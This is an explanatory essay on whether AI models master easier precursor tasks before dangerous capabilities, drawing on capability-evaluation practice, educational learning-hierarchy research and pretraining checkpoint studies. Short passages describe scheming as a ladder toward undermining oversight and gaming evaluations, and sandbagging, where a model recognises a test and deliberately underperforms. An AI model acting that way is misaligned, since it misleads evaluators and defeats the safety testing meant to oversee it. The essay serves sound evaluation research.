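# Do AI models acquire easier sub-skills before harder dangerous capabilities? The evidence

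## The assumption that easier skills come first

Companies that build advanced AI models, and the government institutes that check those models, test for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If testers find such an ability only once a model has it, there is little time to prepare safeguards. They therefore also test for an easier *precursor task*, which they expect models to master before the *target capability* (the dangerous ability), and treat success on it as an early warning. This method relies on the *ordering assumption* that no model reaches the target capability without first being able to do the precursor task.

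In hacking, for example, the target capability might be taking over a company's whole network with no human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulation of such an attack, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. A natural precursor task is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which the solver hacks a target system to recover a hidden string, the flag. Each puzzle tests particular skills in isolation, while the full attack requires chaining dozens of steps together. The reasoning is that a model that can't break into one machine is unlikely to take over a whole network. Testers therefore give the puzzles to every new model. While models fail, the developer carries on. Once a model starts to pass, the developer tightens security and tests more often, but still expects the full attack to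 be some way off.

AISI tests for the target capability directly, in simulation, but in other fields nobody can. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of biological weapons. Testers can't watch an amateur try to build one with a model's help, so they use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions about synthesising a pathogen. Even where a full test exists, developers can't run it constantly, and they want to know how close a model is to the capability as well as whether it has it.

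*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes later, developers reward the model for outputs they want and penalise it for outputs they don't. An *agent* is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and surrounding software (*scaffolding*) that lets it plan and act over many steps. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms above more fully. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, computing power and tuning that testers use to get a model's best performance.

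### Order, gap and ranking

People who rely on precursor tasks tend to run three claims together.

The ordering assumption itself is only that a model never acquires the target before the precursor, so one sound counterexample refutes it for a given pair of tasks. Such a counterexample, called an *inversion*, is a case where a model reliably performs the target but reliably fails the precursor, after testers have tried hard to elicit both.

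A separate claim is that the *warning gap*, the time or amount of training between mastering the precursor and reaching the target, is longer than the interval between tests. The alarm is useful only if this is true. Two consecutive rounds of testing can refute it. Suppose a model fails both tasks in March and its successor passes both in June. The precursor may well have come first, in April, but no test was run between March and June to detect it.

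Another claim is that tasks have the same order of difficulty for models as for people. Testers rely on it because they have to pick a precursor before any model has the target capability. At that point, no model's results can show which skills lead to that capability, so testers depend mostly on expert judgement about what people find easier. The claim would be false if models, as a group, mastered some tasks in the reverse of the order people put them in.

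The human ranking of task difficulty can be a good guide to model difficulty on average and still be wrong about the one pair of tasks that matters, so a high correlation between the two does not settle whether models will learn the easier task in that pair first. The ranking can also be right about that pair despite being a poor guide in general. Even if the order is right, a two-week gap is useless to a developer who tests every three months.

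A table of passes and failures would show any inversion, where a model passes a test of a harder skill but fails a test of an easier one. Robert Gagné, an educational psychologist, used such tables in the 1960s to study the order in which people learn skills.

| | Model passes the target | Model fails the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Model passes the precursor** | Both skills are present; this result alone does not show which came first | The alarm has gone off and the target is still out of reach |
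| **Model fails the precursor** | **Inversion** | No alarm, and no need of one yet |

An empty inversion cell, meaning that no model passes the target while failing the precursor, is weaker evidence than it looks that the precursor is necessary. Suppose testers try 100 models, of which 90 pass the precursor and 10 pass the target. If the two skills were unrelated, we would still expect only one inversion, because 10% of the models fail the precursor and 10% of those would pass the target. Finding none is therefore very little evidence of necessity. For the same reason, a very easy precursor will always seem to come first. Every language model can write a grammatical sentence before it can hack a network, but nobody could use that as a warning of hacking ability.

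### Skills without which the target is impossible

Pistillo and Stix (2024), of Apollo Research, give the fullest account of what a precursor should be in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They borrow from event-tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how accidents unfold in nuclear plants, and define precursors as "but for" skills, meaning simpler skills without which an action is impossible. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs locksmithing, which requires precision and proficiency with tools, which in turn require the ability to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. These causally linked skills form a gradient that ends at a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

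They sketch a similar progression for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals the developers did not intend. At the mild end, a system can reason about itself and the fact that others can affect it. Further along, it can reason about the need to undermine their oversight, then achieve goals covertly, and finally game evaluations unnoticed. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, wants standards bodies to agree on lists like this for every high-impact capability, and companies to use them in their safety policies instead of the looser capability levels.

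By definition, a model cannot have the target capability without a true "but for" skill, so inversions are impossible. But the definition doesn't establish that any actual task qualifies. In the vault example, a thief who has explosives or has bribed a guard needs no locksmithing, so locksmithing is necessary for only one route into the vault. Pistillo and Stix also use a much weaker standard when they describe a thief with locksmithing abilities as "more effective" than one without. A tester can infer that a model lacks the target capability from its failure on the precursor only if the precursor is strictly necessary.

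Some links on their list do look close to logically necessary. It is hard to see how a system could reason about undermining other people's oversight without being able to reason that other people can affect it. But testers don't observe skills. They observe scores on particular tasks, and a model could have the skill and still fail the puzzle that was there to measure it. (Apollo later back-tested precursor tests for scheming against real models, a more direct check than any definition.)

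### The case that nobody can justify the assumption yet

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines each assumption behind precursor testing. In the paper's reconstruction of the procedure from developers' safety plans, evaluators work out how future systems could cause harm, decide which capabilities would appear beforehand, and design tasks to stand in for those capabilities. They then try to get models to do the tasks. If a model succeeds, development or deployment stops until precautions are in place.

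They say that how capabilities arise in models is poorly understood, and that no good method exists for determining that one will arise before another. They grant that some orders are predictable. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they don't think anyone can rigorously show that one capability must come before another. They worry most about systems that act on their own, which might cause harm in inhuman ways that require no competence at the chosen task.

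They also say there is no way to predict how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one. Both abilities might depend on some third factor and appear when it does, or a small increase in scale might take a model from having few of the precursors to having all of them. Evaluators could gain confidence by building a record of correct forecasts, but there may not be many generations of models left for that.

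Barnett and Thiergart's argument is about the burden of proof. They give no example of a model acquiring a harder skill before an easier one, and "cannot at present be justified" is compatible with the assumption being true. The burden matters a great deal if a developer offers a model's failure on a precursor test as proof of safety, but less if the test is one of several sources of warning. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development where such assumptions lack adequate justification. An order that held nineteen times in twenty would still be useful, and experiments can test whether it holds that often.

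A companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, lays out three scenarios.

- **Adequate gap.** The precursor appears, a scheduled test catches it, and the developer has safeguards ready before the dangerous capability arrives.
- **Short gap.** The order is right, but the dangerous capability arrives before the next scheduled test.
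- **No warning.** The dangerous capability emerges with no precursor ahead of it.

The last of these covers two situations. In one, the model never develops the expected precursor, so a test of both tasks would show it passing the harder one and failing the easier one. In the other, a common cause produces the precursor and the target at the same time, so a test would show the model passing both, which would not look unusual. A better elicitation method, for example, could suddenly bring out both in an existing model. Testing more often helps when the gap between precursor and target is short, but it doesn't help in either of these cases, where the precursor gives no warning.

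Developers plan for the short gap between easier skills and dangerous capabilities, usually with a "safety buffer". The buffer is measured in months or in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" that flag when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. These measures all assume that models acquire the easier skills first.

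In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present a formal model that places every danger on a single line from mild to severe and takes the most severe level that any test detects as its estimate. If tests are equally sensitive all along the line, with a detection rate *r* per unit of severity, the chance that the estimate falls short of the truth by *d* units or more is exp(−*r* × *d*). With *r* at 2, the tests miss by a whole unit or more about 14% of the time. Limited testing therefore gives late warning even if AI systems always acquire milder capabilities before more severe ones. The model assumes that they do, so it would count a pass at a severe level alongside a failure at a milder one as a missed detection. Bova and colleagues call the support for putting everything on one line "tentative", and it amounts to evaluators' expectation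 that more severe capabilities are harder for AI systems to achieve.

Few studies have measured the gap between a warning signal and the capability it predicts. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) did so using repeated training runs with different random starting points. Its signal combined a measurement of the model's internal workings with a graded score on its behaviour, because either alone gave false alarms. The capability appeared after 1.11 to 1.36 times as much training as the signal took to appear. If the signal appeared at step 100,000, the capability would appear between steps 111,000 and 136,000. That gap is long enough to be useful if developers test every 5,000 steps, but too short if they test only each time the amount of training doubles. The paper states that it does not establish whether the result applies to frontier models.

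### How noise produces false inversions

Counting inversions requires accounting for chance, because an agent that solves a task once may fail it on another attempt even if nothing has changed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out the standard approach, which is to treat each attempt as a weighted coin toss and estimate the true success rate from repeated attempts.

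If a model's true success rate is 80% on the precursor and 50% on the target, the precursor is easier for it, as the testers expected. But with one independent attempt at each, the model has a 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, chance of failing the precursor and passing the target, which would look like an inversion where there is none. Across twenty such models, the chance of at least one false inversion is about 88%.

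Repeating each task prevents most false inversions. If the model gets ten attempts at each task and at least five successes count as a pass, it fails the precursor only 0.6% of the time and passes the target 62% of the time. The chance of both happening is the product of the two, which lowers the false inversion rate to about 0.4%. Noise can also hide a real inversion. If the original rates are swapped, so that the model is better at the target, single attempts show the inversion only 40% of the time.

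Swings of this size are realistic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a benchmark of 500 software repairs. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single try. Given five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from their output, did not make the results repeatable. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was noise between runs, unrelated to how the agent was set up.

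Testers also need to use the same pass mark for the precursor and the target. An attacker may need to succeed only once, so testers have good reason to count a target as reached after a single success. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish AISI's 32-step attack, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, which would count as a failure under a pass mark of five. But if testers require only one success on the target and success every time on the precursor, the mismatch can produce an "inversion". With five attempts at each, and success rates of 80% on the precursor and 50% on the target, they would see one 65% of the time.

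### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Repeating a test doesn't correct for a poor set-up. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a security benchmark when the benchmark's makers first ran it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the same model, inside a better scaffold, exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when given several. A tester who had used the original set-up for the precursor task would have recorded a clear failure, and if the model had later succeeded at something harder, the harder skill would have seemed to come first.

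Unequal effort makes this more likely. Testers tend to give the target the elaborate tools and the large budget because it is the interesting test. On simulated network attacks, AISI found gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out how testers elicited them is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

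A model might also recognise a test, for example of hacking skill, and deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If it sandbags only on the precursor, perhaps because a capture-the-flag puzzle is easy to recognise as a test, the table will show a false inversion. If it sandbags only on the target, the warning gap will look longer than it is. Further training on the task can sometimes bring out the hidden ability, though Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires examples from people who can already do the task.

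If a model shows a dangerous capability but fails a test of an easier precursor skill, defenders of the ordering assumption can always say that the model had the skill and the test missed it. Testers can always try harder to elicit a skill, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that there is no clear boundary on how much elicitation is enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The assumption is therefore testable only if researchers set the elicitation effort for both tasks before they see the results. Even if the model did have the precursor skill, a developer relying on that skill as a warning gets none when the test misses it.

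## Learning hierarchies in human instruction

Educational psychologists have tested claims about the order in which people learn skills since the early 1960s. Robert Gagné's work on the question began when some people got much further than others in a self-teaching course he and a colleague had written on writing formulas for the sums of number series. In *Learning Hierarchies*, Gagné (1968) recalls that he suspected the weaker learners lacked particular skills that the course required but didn't teach, though he could have attributed the difference to intelligence.

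To find those skills, he started from the final task and asked what a person must already be able to do to learn it from verbal instructions alone, without practice. He then asked the same question about each answer and ended up with nine skills beneath the final one, an arrangement he called a *learning hierarchy*. Each link in the hierarchy is a claim about *positive transfer*, meaning that having the lower skill makes the higher one easier to learn.

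### Seven learners and nine skills

Gagné tested the arrangement in his 1962 paper "The acquisition of knowledge". Two of his seven learners could do all nine subordinate tasks but not the final one. Two others could not do two of the nine, one could not do three, and two could not do four. He taught each person the tasks they could not do and then gave directions for the final task. Six of the seven then wrote formulas for four number series they had never seen.

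The learners' passes and failures before the teaching also fitted his order. Anyone who had a given skill had every skill below it. Luck is a poor explanation for this, even with only seven people. If all nine skills were equally hard, a learner who lacked two would lack exactly the top two only one time in 36. But the same pattern would appear if the top skills were harder or if schools taught them later, and neither would make the lower skills necessary for learning the higher ones.

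Gagné's question is also an awkward way to choose a warning sign, because it picks out skills that leave the learner as close as possible to the target task. Once his learners had all nine skills, six of them could perform the target task with only a set of verbal directions. For a language model, verbal directions are a prompt, so a precursor chosen by Gagné's method might appear when the model needs only one good prompt to perform the target task.

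His claims became weaker over time. In 1963 he proposed that nobody could learn a topic without first mastering the topics beneath it. By 1968 he accepted that a person might skip a step, bring in a skill from another field, or combine skills in a way the diagram didn't show. He now thought a hierarchy showed the route with the greatest expected transfer for a group of learners about whom we know only their starting skills. In a study of adding positive and negative numbers, 73% of the learners who had acquired a particular subordinate skill achieved the task above it, against 9% of those who hadn't. This is strong evidence of transfer, but it also means that some learners managed the harder task without the supposed prerequisite, though measurement error may explain some of these cases.

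### Tests that approve the wrong order

To check a link between two skills, Gagné's group counted the learners who passed both or failed both, then divided that number by the sum of itself and the number of inversions (learners who passed only the higher skill). They left out learners who passed only the lower skill, and they accepted the link if the ratio was at least 0.90.

Suppose 80 out of 100 children pass both skills, 10 fail both, 6 pass only the lower and 4 pass only the higher. The ratio is 90/94, or 0.96, so the link is approved. If we reverse the order and treat the higher skill as the prerequisite, the ratio is 90/96, or 0.94, and that link is approved too. Both ratios are high because they mostly count the 90 children who have both skills or neither, and those children's results don't show which skill came first.

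*On Validating Learning Hierarchies* (Phillips and Kane, 1974) divided whole-number addition into 33 levels and tested two groups of 111 schoolchildren. One group got the questions in logical order, and the other got the same questions shuffled separately within the easier and harder halves. The average ratio between neighbouring levels was 0.97 for the logical order and 0.96 for the shuffled one.

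Louis Guttman's scaling method, from the 1940s, evaluates a whole set of items at once. On a perfect Guttman scale, everyone who passes an item also passes all the easier ones, so you can tell from a person's total score exactly which items they passed. Here is a small example with one exception.

| Learner | Item 1 (easiest) | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
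| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| D | Pass | **Fail** | **Pass** | Fail |
| E | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In *The Development of Optimal Instructional Sequences*, Phillips gives the *coefficient of reproducibility* as one minus the ratio of errors to responses. An error is a pass on a higher item after a failure on a lower one. Learner D makes the only error in 20 responses, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, above Guttman's minimum of 0.90.

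But three people in this table can do item 3, and one of them can't do item 2, so using item 2 as a warning of item 3 would have missed a third of the cases. The data fit the scale equally well if items 2 and 3 swap places. D then fits, C becomes the exception, and the coefficient is still 0.95. Phillips and Kane found much the same with their addition test, where the coefficient was 0.94 for the logical order and 0.91 for the shuffled one.

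Researchers can also get a high coefficient by fitting the order to the answers. In 1966, Cox and Graham reported 0.97 for a test of elementary addition, but only after their first order had failed and they had rearranged it. Gagné thought this reasonable, since a failed prediction shows that one particular hierarchy is wrong without disproving the general idea. Teachers can revise a hierarchy after seeing the answers, but safety testers have to choose a precursor in advance.

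### White's critique and the studies that followed

Richard White reviewed the field in 1973 and found faults in almost every study. According to Murray's summary of the review in *A Study Investigating Two Hierarchical Models*, the samples were small, the skills were loosely defined, and researchers often tested each skill with a single question. Many tested learners only at the end of the course, or left out the teaching altogether. Nobody had a test that allowed for measurement error. White concluded that the research had not established even one step of any hierarchy in a quantitatively meaningful way.

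He recommended at least 150 learners and two or more questions per skill, asked right after the teaching. He and Clark also devised a statistical test. For each pair of skills, it counts the people who get every question on the lower skill wrong and every question on the higher skill right, and compares that count with the number expected from careless slips and lucky answers. If the count is too high, the link between the two skills is removed from the hierarchy.

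White's most rigorous proposal was to teach the skills in every possible order, each to a different group, and see which order worked best. This would separate true prerequisites from skills that schools merely happen to teach first. But Gagné's nine skills alone would require 362,880 groups, which is far too many to be practical.

Peter Airasian and William Bart's *ordering theory*, from the same period, does not assume that skills form a single line. It tests whether the inversions for each pair of skills stay within a limit chosen in advance. The surviving links can form a branching diagram in which some skills have no order between them. Murray allowed limits of 1%, 2% and 5%. Because these are percentages of the whole sample, a link can survive even when many people with the higher skill lack the lower one. Suppose 20 people out of 200 have the higher skill, and 10 of them lack the lower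 one. Only 5% of the sample breaks the order, so the link survives at the loosest limit, even though half the people with the higher skill reached it by some other route.

Human learners departed from the predicted order often enough that a plausible diagram of a learning hierarchy is, by itself, weak evidence of the order in which skills are acquired. The table lists results from Gagné, Murray, and Phillips and Kane.

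| Subject | Learners | What happened to the predicted order |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of number series | 7 | No exceptions |
| Whole-number addition | 111 children | Every link but one scored at least 0.90; the other scored 0.84 |
| Volume of displaced water | 120 children | Five of six levels fell in order |
| Balance and inclined plane | Ninth-graders | Held for the balance, failed for the plane with the same pupils |
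| Mass, length, time and speed | 200 pupils in grades 7 to 10 | Pupils grasped speed before time, against the prediction |
| Momentum | 160 children aged 5 to 8 | Momentum, predicted to come last, came first |
| Weather forecasting | Fourth-graders | Little or no transfer between levels |

These results can't be averaged into one failure rate because the researchers measured different things and some studies had no teaching stage, but the failures are still informative.

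In a 1967 study by Raven, children solved a momentum task before a speed task, but this inversion of the logical order depended on what counted as understanding momentum. Momentum is mass times velocity, so a logical analysis puts mass and speed first. Murray objected that the momentum task required only a rough sense of how hard something pushes, while the speed task required children to relate distance to time. When Murray tested 197 pupils in grades one to eight, with numerical problems for the older ones, a revised logical order held up with little change.

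Murray's fix is sensible, but it shows how easily a proposed learning order can be saved by redefining its highest skill. Murray's questions were also unreliable measures. Of 165 pupils who took two questions on the formal idea of momentum, 36 answered one correctly and 42 answered the other correctly, but only 16 answered both correctly. Testers who each used a different one of these questions would have credited largely different sets of pupils with understanding the idea.

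Gagné helped design the weather hierarchy and had found it highly plausible. He later decided that it listed things a child should know, when it should have listed things a child could do. In his revised view, hierarchies describe skills, not facts, since a person can learn facts in almost any order. This is grounds for caution about using multiple-choice knowledge tests as precursors to dangerous capabilities, because his view gives no reason to expect models to learn the tested facts in a fixed order.

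White and Gagné (1974), in *Past and future research on learning hierarchies*, judged that research into whether hierarchies are valid was "virtually at an end" because recent studies had given them more support. However, a later paper, *Cumulative Ordering as Evidence of Construct Validity for Assessments of Developmental Attributes*, describes examples of knowledge building up in a demonstrated order as rare and confined to the early literature.

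### Several routes to one skill

Ordering theory allows branches, but each link has the form "this skill requires that one". In 1985 Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced *knowledge spaces*, which also allow "this skill requires at least one of those two".

Take the sum 305 − 98. A child can do it by borrowing across the columns. A child can also count up, adding 2 to reach 100 and then 205 to reach 305, for an answer of 207. Call basic number facts *a*, borrowing *b*, counting up *c* and the whole sum *d*. If *b* and *c* both need *a*, and *d* needs either *b* or *c*, the possible *knowledge states* (the sets of things one child can do) are:

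- nothing, or {a}
- {a, b}, {a, c} or {a, b, c}
- {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} or {a, b, c, d}

Doignon and Falmagne require that combining any two possible states also gives a possible state, and this list meets that condition. A learning route is a path through the states that adds one skill at a time. One child may learn *a*, then *b*, then *d*, while another learns *a*, then *c*, then *d*.

In this space, neither *b* nor *c* alone is a precursor of *d*; only "*b* or *c*" is. A tester who watches only for borrowing will get no warning from the child who counts up. The tester could watch for both, but failure on both rules out *d* only if there is no third route. This is the same problem as with the vault and the bribed guard.

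This problem is often hard to see in school data. If teachers show every child how to borrow and almost nobody how to count up, nearly all the children who can do the sum can also borrow. Guttman's coefficient will be high, the hierarchy may pass the White and Clark test, and borrowing will look necessary.

### What carries over from people to models

The case for borrowing human hierarchies rests on several premises, and some travel better than others.

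One premise of learning hierarchies is that learners meet the material in roughly the same order, as schoolchildren do. Phillips and Kane warn that children's answers will reflect the sequence in which they were taught, whether or not the skills themselves require it. Pretraining data mixes nursery rhymes with research papers, and a model may see thousands of examples of a supposedly advanced skill but hardly any of an elementary one that people seldom write down. There is therefore no reason to expect models to learn skills in an order that comes only from the school timetable.

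The nearest human comparison is an experiment in which people study scrambled lessons. Payne, Krathwohl and Gordon found in 1967 that presentation order made no difference to what adults learned. Phillips cites several later studies in which people with ordered lessons did better, finishing sooner, making fewer errors or solving harder problems. These studies mostly measured the end result and don't show the order in which people with scrambled lessons picked up the skills, which is what a tester wants to know. Gagné guessed that the skills would still build on each other in order, however the lessons were arranged.

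Another premise is that learners share the same limits. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they usually have to practise a component until it is automatic before they can build on it. This limit is built into Gagné's question, which is about what a person could learn from instructions without practice. A model that can keep a whole manual in view while it works might skip several levels of the hierarchy.

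Physical experience also affects the order in which people learn skills. Murray suggests that a young child's first idea of momentum comes from feeling things push, which would explain why Raven's children could judge a push before they could compare speeds. A language model has no such experience, but it has been trained on many worked problems about distance and time, so it could easily learn to compare speeds before it learns to judge a push.

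Even Gagné's original nine skills seem specific to the course he studied. They included finding a number in a table from the letters of its row and column, and picking out numbers that formed certain patterns of lines. Gagné stressed that these skills had no logical connection with number series. People needed them because the course laid the series out in a table, and a learner who found the formula by algebra would not need them. His best-known result therefore concerns the kind of prerequisite that is least likely to carry over.

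Containment does carry over. It means that every way of doing the target task includes doing the precursor, as adding long columns of figures the usual way includes adding single digits. Under the same conditions, the chance of completing the whole task can't exceed the chance of completing any step it requires. If a task has five independent steps and a learner manages each one half the time, it will complete the whole task about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to 77%. The steps become reliable before the whole does, and the calculation doesn't depend on memory, bodies or schooling.

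A model could still fail a separate test of a step it can perform as part of the target task, much as Murray's pupils answered one momentum question correctly and missed a matching one. A software tool might also do the step for the model, so the model never needs the skill.

It is harder to tell whether positive transfer applies to models. Gagné compared the skills in his hierarchies to the subroutines of a computer program, and any learner that builds new abilities from old ones should benefit from having the old ones. That gives some reason to expect models to learn many things in an order similar to ours. But a model with enough examples of the harder task may not need the easier skills first. Researchers can check this more directly than White could, because they can save copies of a model throughout its training and give every copy the same tests.

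## The order in which language models learn skills during pretraining

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that developers save during training, to test what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis. The hypothesis is that skills emerge in a stable order that is much the same across models, and that a skill that combines others never emerges before them. The second claim is the ordering assumption, with the component skills as precursors and the combined skill as the target.

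### Tasks built from other tasks

Liu and colleagues built their target tasks from simpler ones, so they didn't have to guess which skills lead to each target. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string of letters, making a noun plural, naming a country's capital or doing a short sum, and chained some of them together to make 38 composite tasks. In one composite, the model is given "run" and has to answer "RUNNING". Its component tasks are putting a verb in the -ing form ("run" to "running") and capitalizing a letter ("b" to "B").

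The *emergence point* of a task is the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy passes a threshold, which is 80% in the main results. The components are expected to emerge before the composite, as when a model passes the threshold on capitals after 40 billion tokens of training, on -ing forms after 80 billion and on the composite after 120 billion. If it had passed on the composite after 60 billion, the composite would have emerged before one of its components, and after 20 billion, before both.

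The models came from four families with public checkpoints: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. They had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or the first 300 billion for Pythia, whose training ended there. They report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

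### Agreement between models

Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence point in each model and computed the rank correlation between every pair of models. The correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged .81 across all pairs of models and ranged from .64 to .93. A correlation of .81 means that two models learn roughly four out of five pairs of tasks in the same order.

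Models generally learned to copy first, then to make simple changes to strings, pick facts out of a passage and work out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic later still. The order doesn't seem to depend much on the exact mix of training data. Amber, trained mostly on ordinary prose, and Crystal, a model from the same family trained on a mix with much more code, learned skills in orders that correlated at .87. The lowest correlation, .64, was between the smallest model and the largest. This makes the finding somewhat less useful to safety testers, who usually want to predict the behaviour of a large new model from smaller or older ones.

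The text lists nine models, which make 36 pairs, but the main table of correlations has ten, which make 45. Leaving out the extra model, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, changes the average correlation only from .81 to .82.

A bigger worry is that Liu and colleagues put all the tasks a model never mastered in one group at the end of its ranking. If two models both fail to learn the same twenty tasks, those tasks tie for last place in both rankings and raise the correlation, although neither model learned them in any order. Some of the .81 correlation therefore comes from the same tasks being too hard for both models.

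### Why a relative threshold weakens the agreement

Agreement fell sharply when Liu and colleagues also tried a relative definition of emergence, under which a task emerges once the model reaches some fraction of its own best score on that task.

| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accuracy (main result, ten models) | .81 | .64 | .93 |
| 50% accuracy | .86 | .60 | .96 |
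| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints in a row | .79 | .60 | .96 |
| Half of the model's best score | .53 | .09 | .87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | .50 | .08 | .77 |

Suppose one model eventually scores 90% on a task and another peaks at 5%. If learning the task means reaching 80% of a model's own best score, the first model has to reach 72%, but the second needs only 4%, which it might get by luck at an early checkpoint. The weaker model would then count as having learned the task early, whereas under the fixed rule it sensibly counts as never having learned it. Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation. For safety purposes, the fixed rule is better because testers want to know whether a model can do something.

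But the drop also narrows the claim to one about the order in which models become good at tasks. There is much weaker evidence that they share a schedule on which each skill develops. If a model starts to improve at two tasks at the same time, and eventually reaches 99% on one and 82% on the other, it will probably cross 80% much sooner on the first. A fixed mark therefore reflects both when a model learns a task and how good it ever gets at it. The relative rule removes most of the second factor, and some pairs of models then show no detectable agreement. The correlation between the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the largest OLMo-2, for example, falls from .66 to .08.

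### Composites that came before their components

The ordering assumption depends more on the composite tasks. Liu and colleagues report 76 cases. The composite emerged no earlier than either component in 54 of them (71%), before one component in 19, and before both in 3. In one place they write that composite skills "reliably emerge after" their components, which is too strong for a rate of 71%. They don't explain how 38 composites gave 76 cases, but some of their correlations use as many as 107 tasks, so the full set was evidently larger than the 91 they describe.

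Even the 54 are weaker support than they look. "No earlier" includes ties, so a composite counts even if the model learned it between the same two checkpoints as its component. Composites that require spelling a word backwards usually stayed at zero accuracy throughout training. If the count includes them, they fit the hypothesis only because the models never learned them.

The 22 exceptions are also doubtful, because the capitals test has only 26 items, one for each letter. A model with an 85% chance of getting each item right will miss the 80% mark about 18% of the time on that test, compared with about 4% on the 178-item "RUNNING" composite. A model could therefore easily seem to learn capitals later than it did.

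In all three cases where models learned a composite before either of its components, one component was finding the first letter. A similar pattern appears in *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), which trained four small models, tested them on the same suite of tasks and kept the 17 tasks on which at least one model reached 80%. In three of the 17, the model must capitalise, lowercase or pluralise a word and then give its first letter. The plain first-letter task isn't among the 17.

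The test items probably explain this. The sample item for the plain task is a whole phrase ("the cat went up the tree", answer "t"), while the composites use single words, so the "component" may be the harder test. Some composites can also be solved without their components. The first letter of "children" is the first letter of "child", so a model doesn't have to form the plural. Another task asks for the last letter of a word spelled backwards, which is the word's first letter, and the list has no task for reversal itself.

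These odd results count somewhat less against the hypothesis, since a composite task that can be done without its component isn't a fair test of it. But Liu and colleagues designed these chains of single-word tasks so that the prerequisites would be known exactly, and there were still other ways to do them. Someone listing the prerequisites of a network attack is likely to miss many more alternatives.

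### Simplicity, usefulness and frequency

One explanation for a shared order is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler patterns before more complex ones. For example, language models first learn to predict a word from the one before it, then from the last two, and so on. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers often leave "simple" vague, and that existing measures apply to mathematical functions and can't rank tasks. Without an independent measure of simplicity, researchers can use the idea to explain almost any order after the fact.

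In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's abilities consist of indivisible skills and pieces of knowledge, or quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. Under this *quanta hypothesis*, some quanta reduce prediction errors more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. If every quantum helps by the same amount when it applies, the most useful quanta are those that apply most often. They assume that frequencies follow a power law, in which the *k*-th most common quantum applies to a share of the data proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), and that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. With α at 0.4, the value in their main experiment, the tenth most common quantum takes about 25 times as long to learn as the most common one.

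For that experiment, Michaud and colleagues made 500 subtasks of equal difficulty. Each asks whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of ones and zeros is odd or even. They made some subtasks much more common than others, and the networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. The pattern was less clear in real language, where larger models improved in several stages on most of the words they examined. This suggests that predicting a single word usually draws on many quanta.

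The hypothesis doesn't depend on what people find hard. It predicts that a model will learn to recite the long, legalistic text of a standard software licence before it learns to reverse "cat", because the licence appears in an enormous number of files and people rarely write words backwards. A six-year-old would learn these in the opposite order. The models that Liu and colleagues tested learned to translate words between English and French but mostly failed to reverse them. Frequency may not be the only reason, since models read word fragments rather than individual letters.

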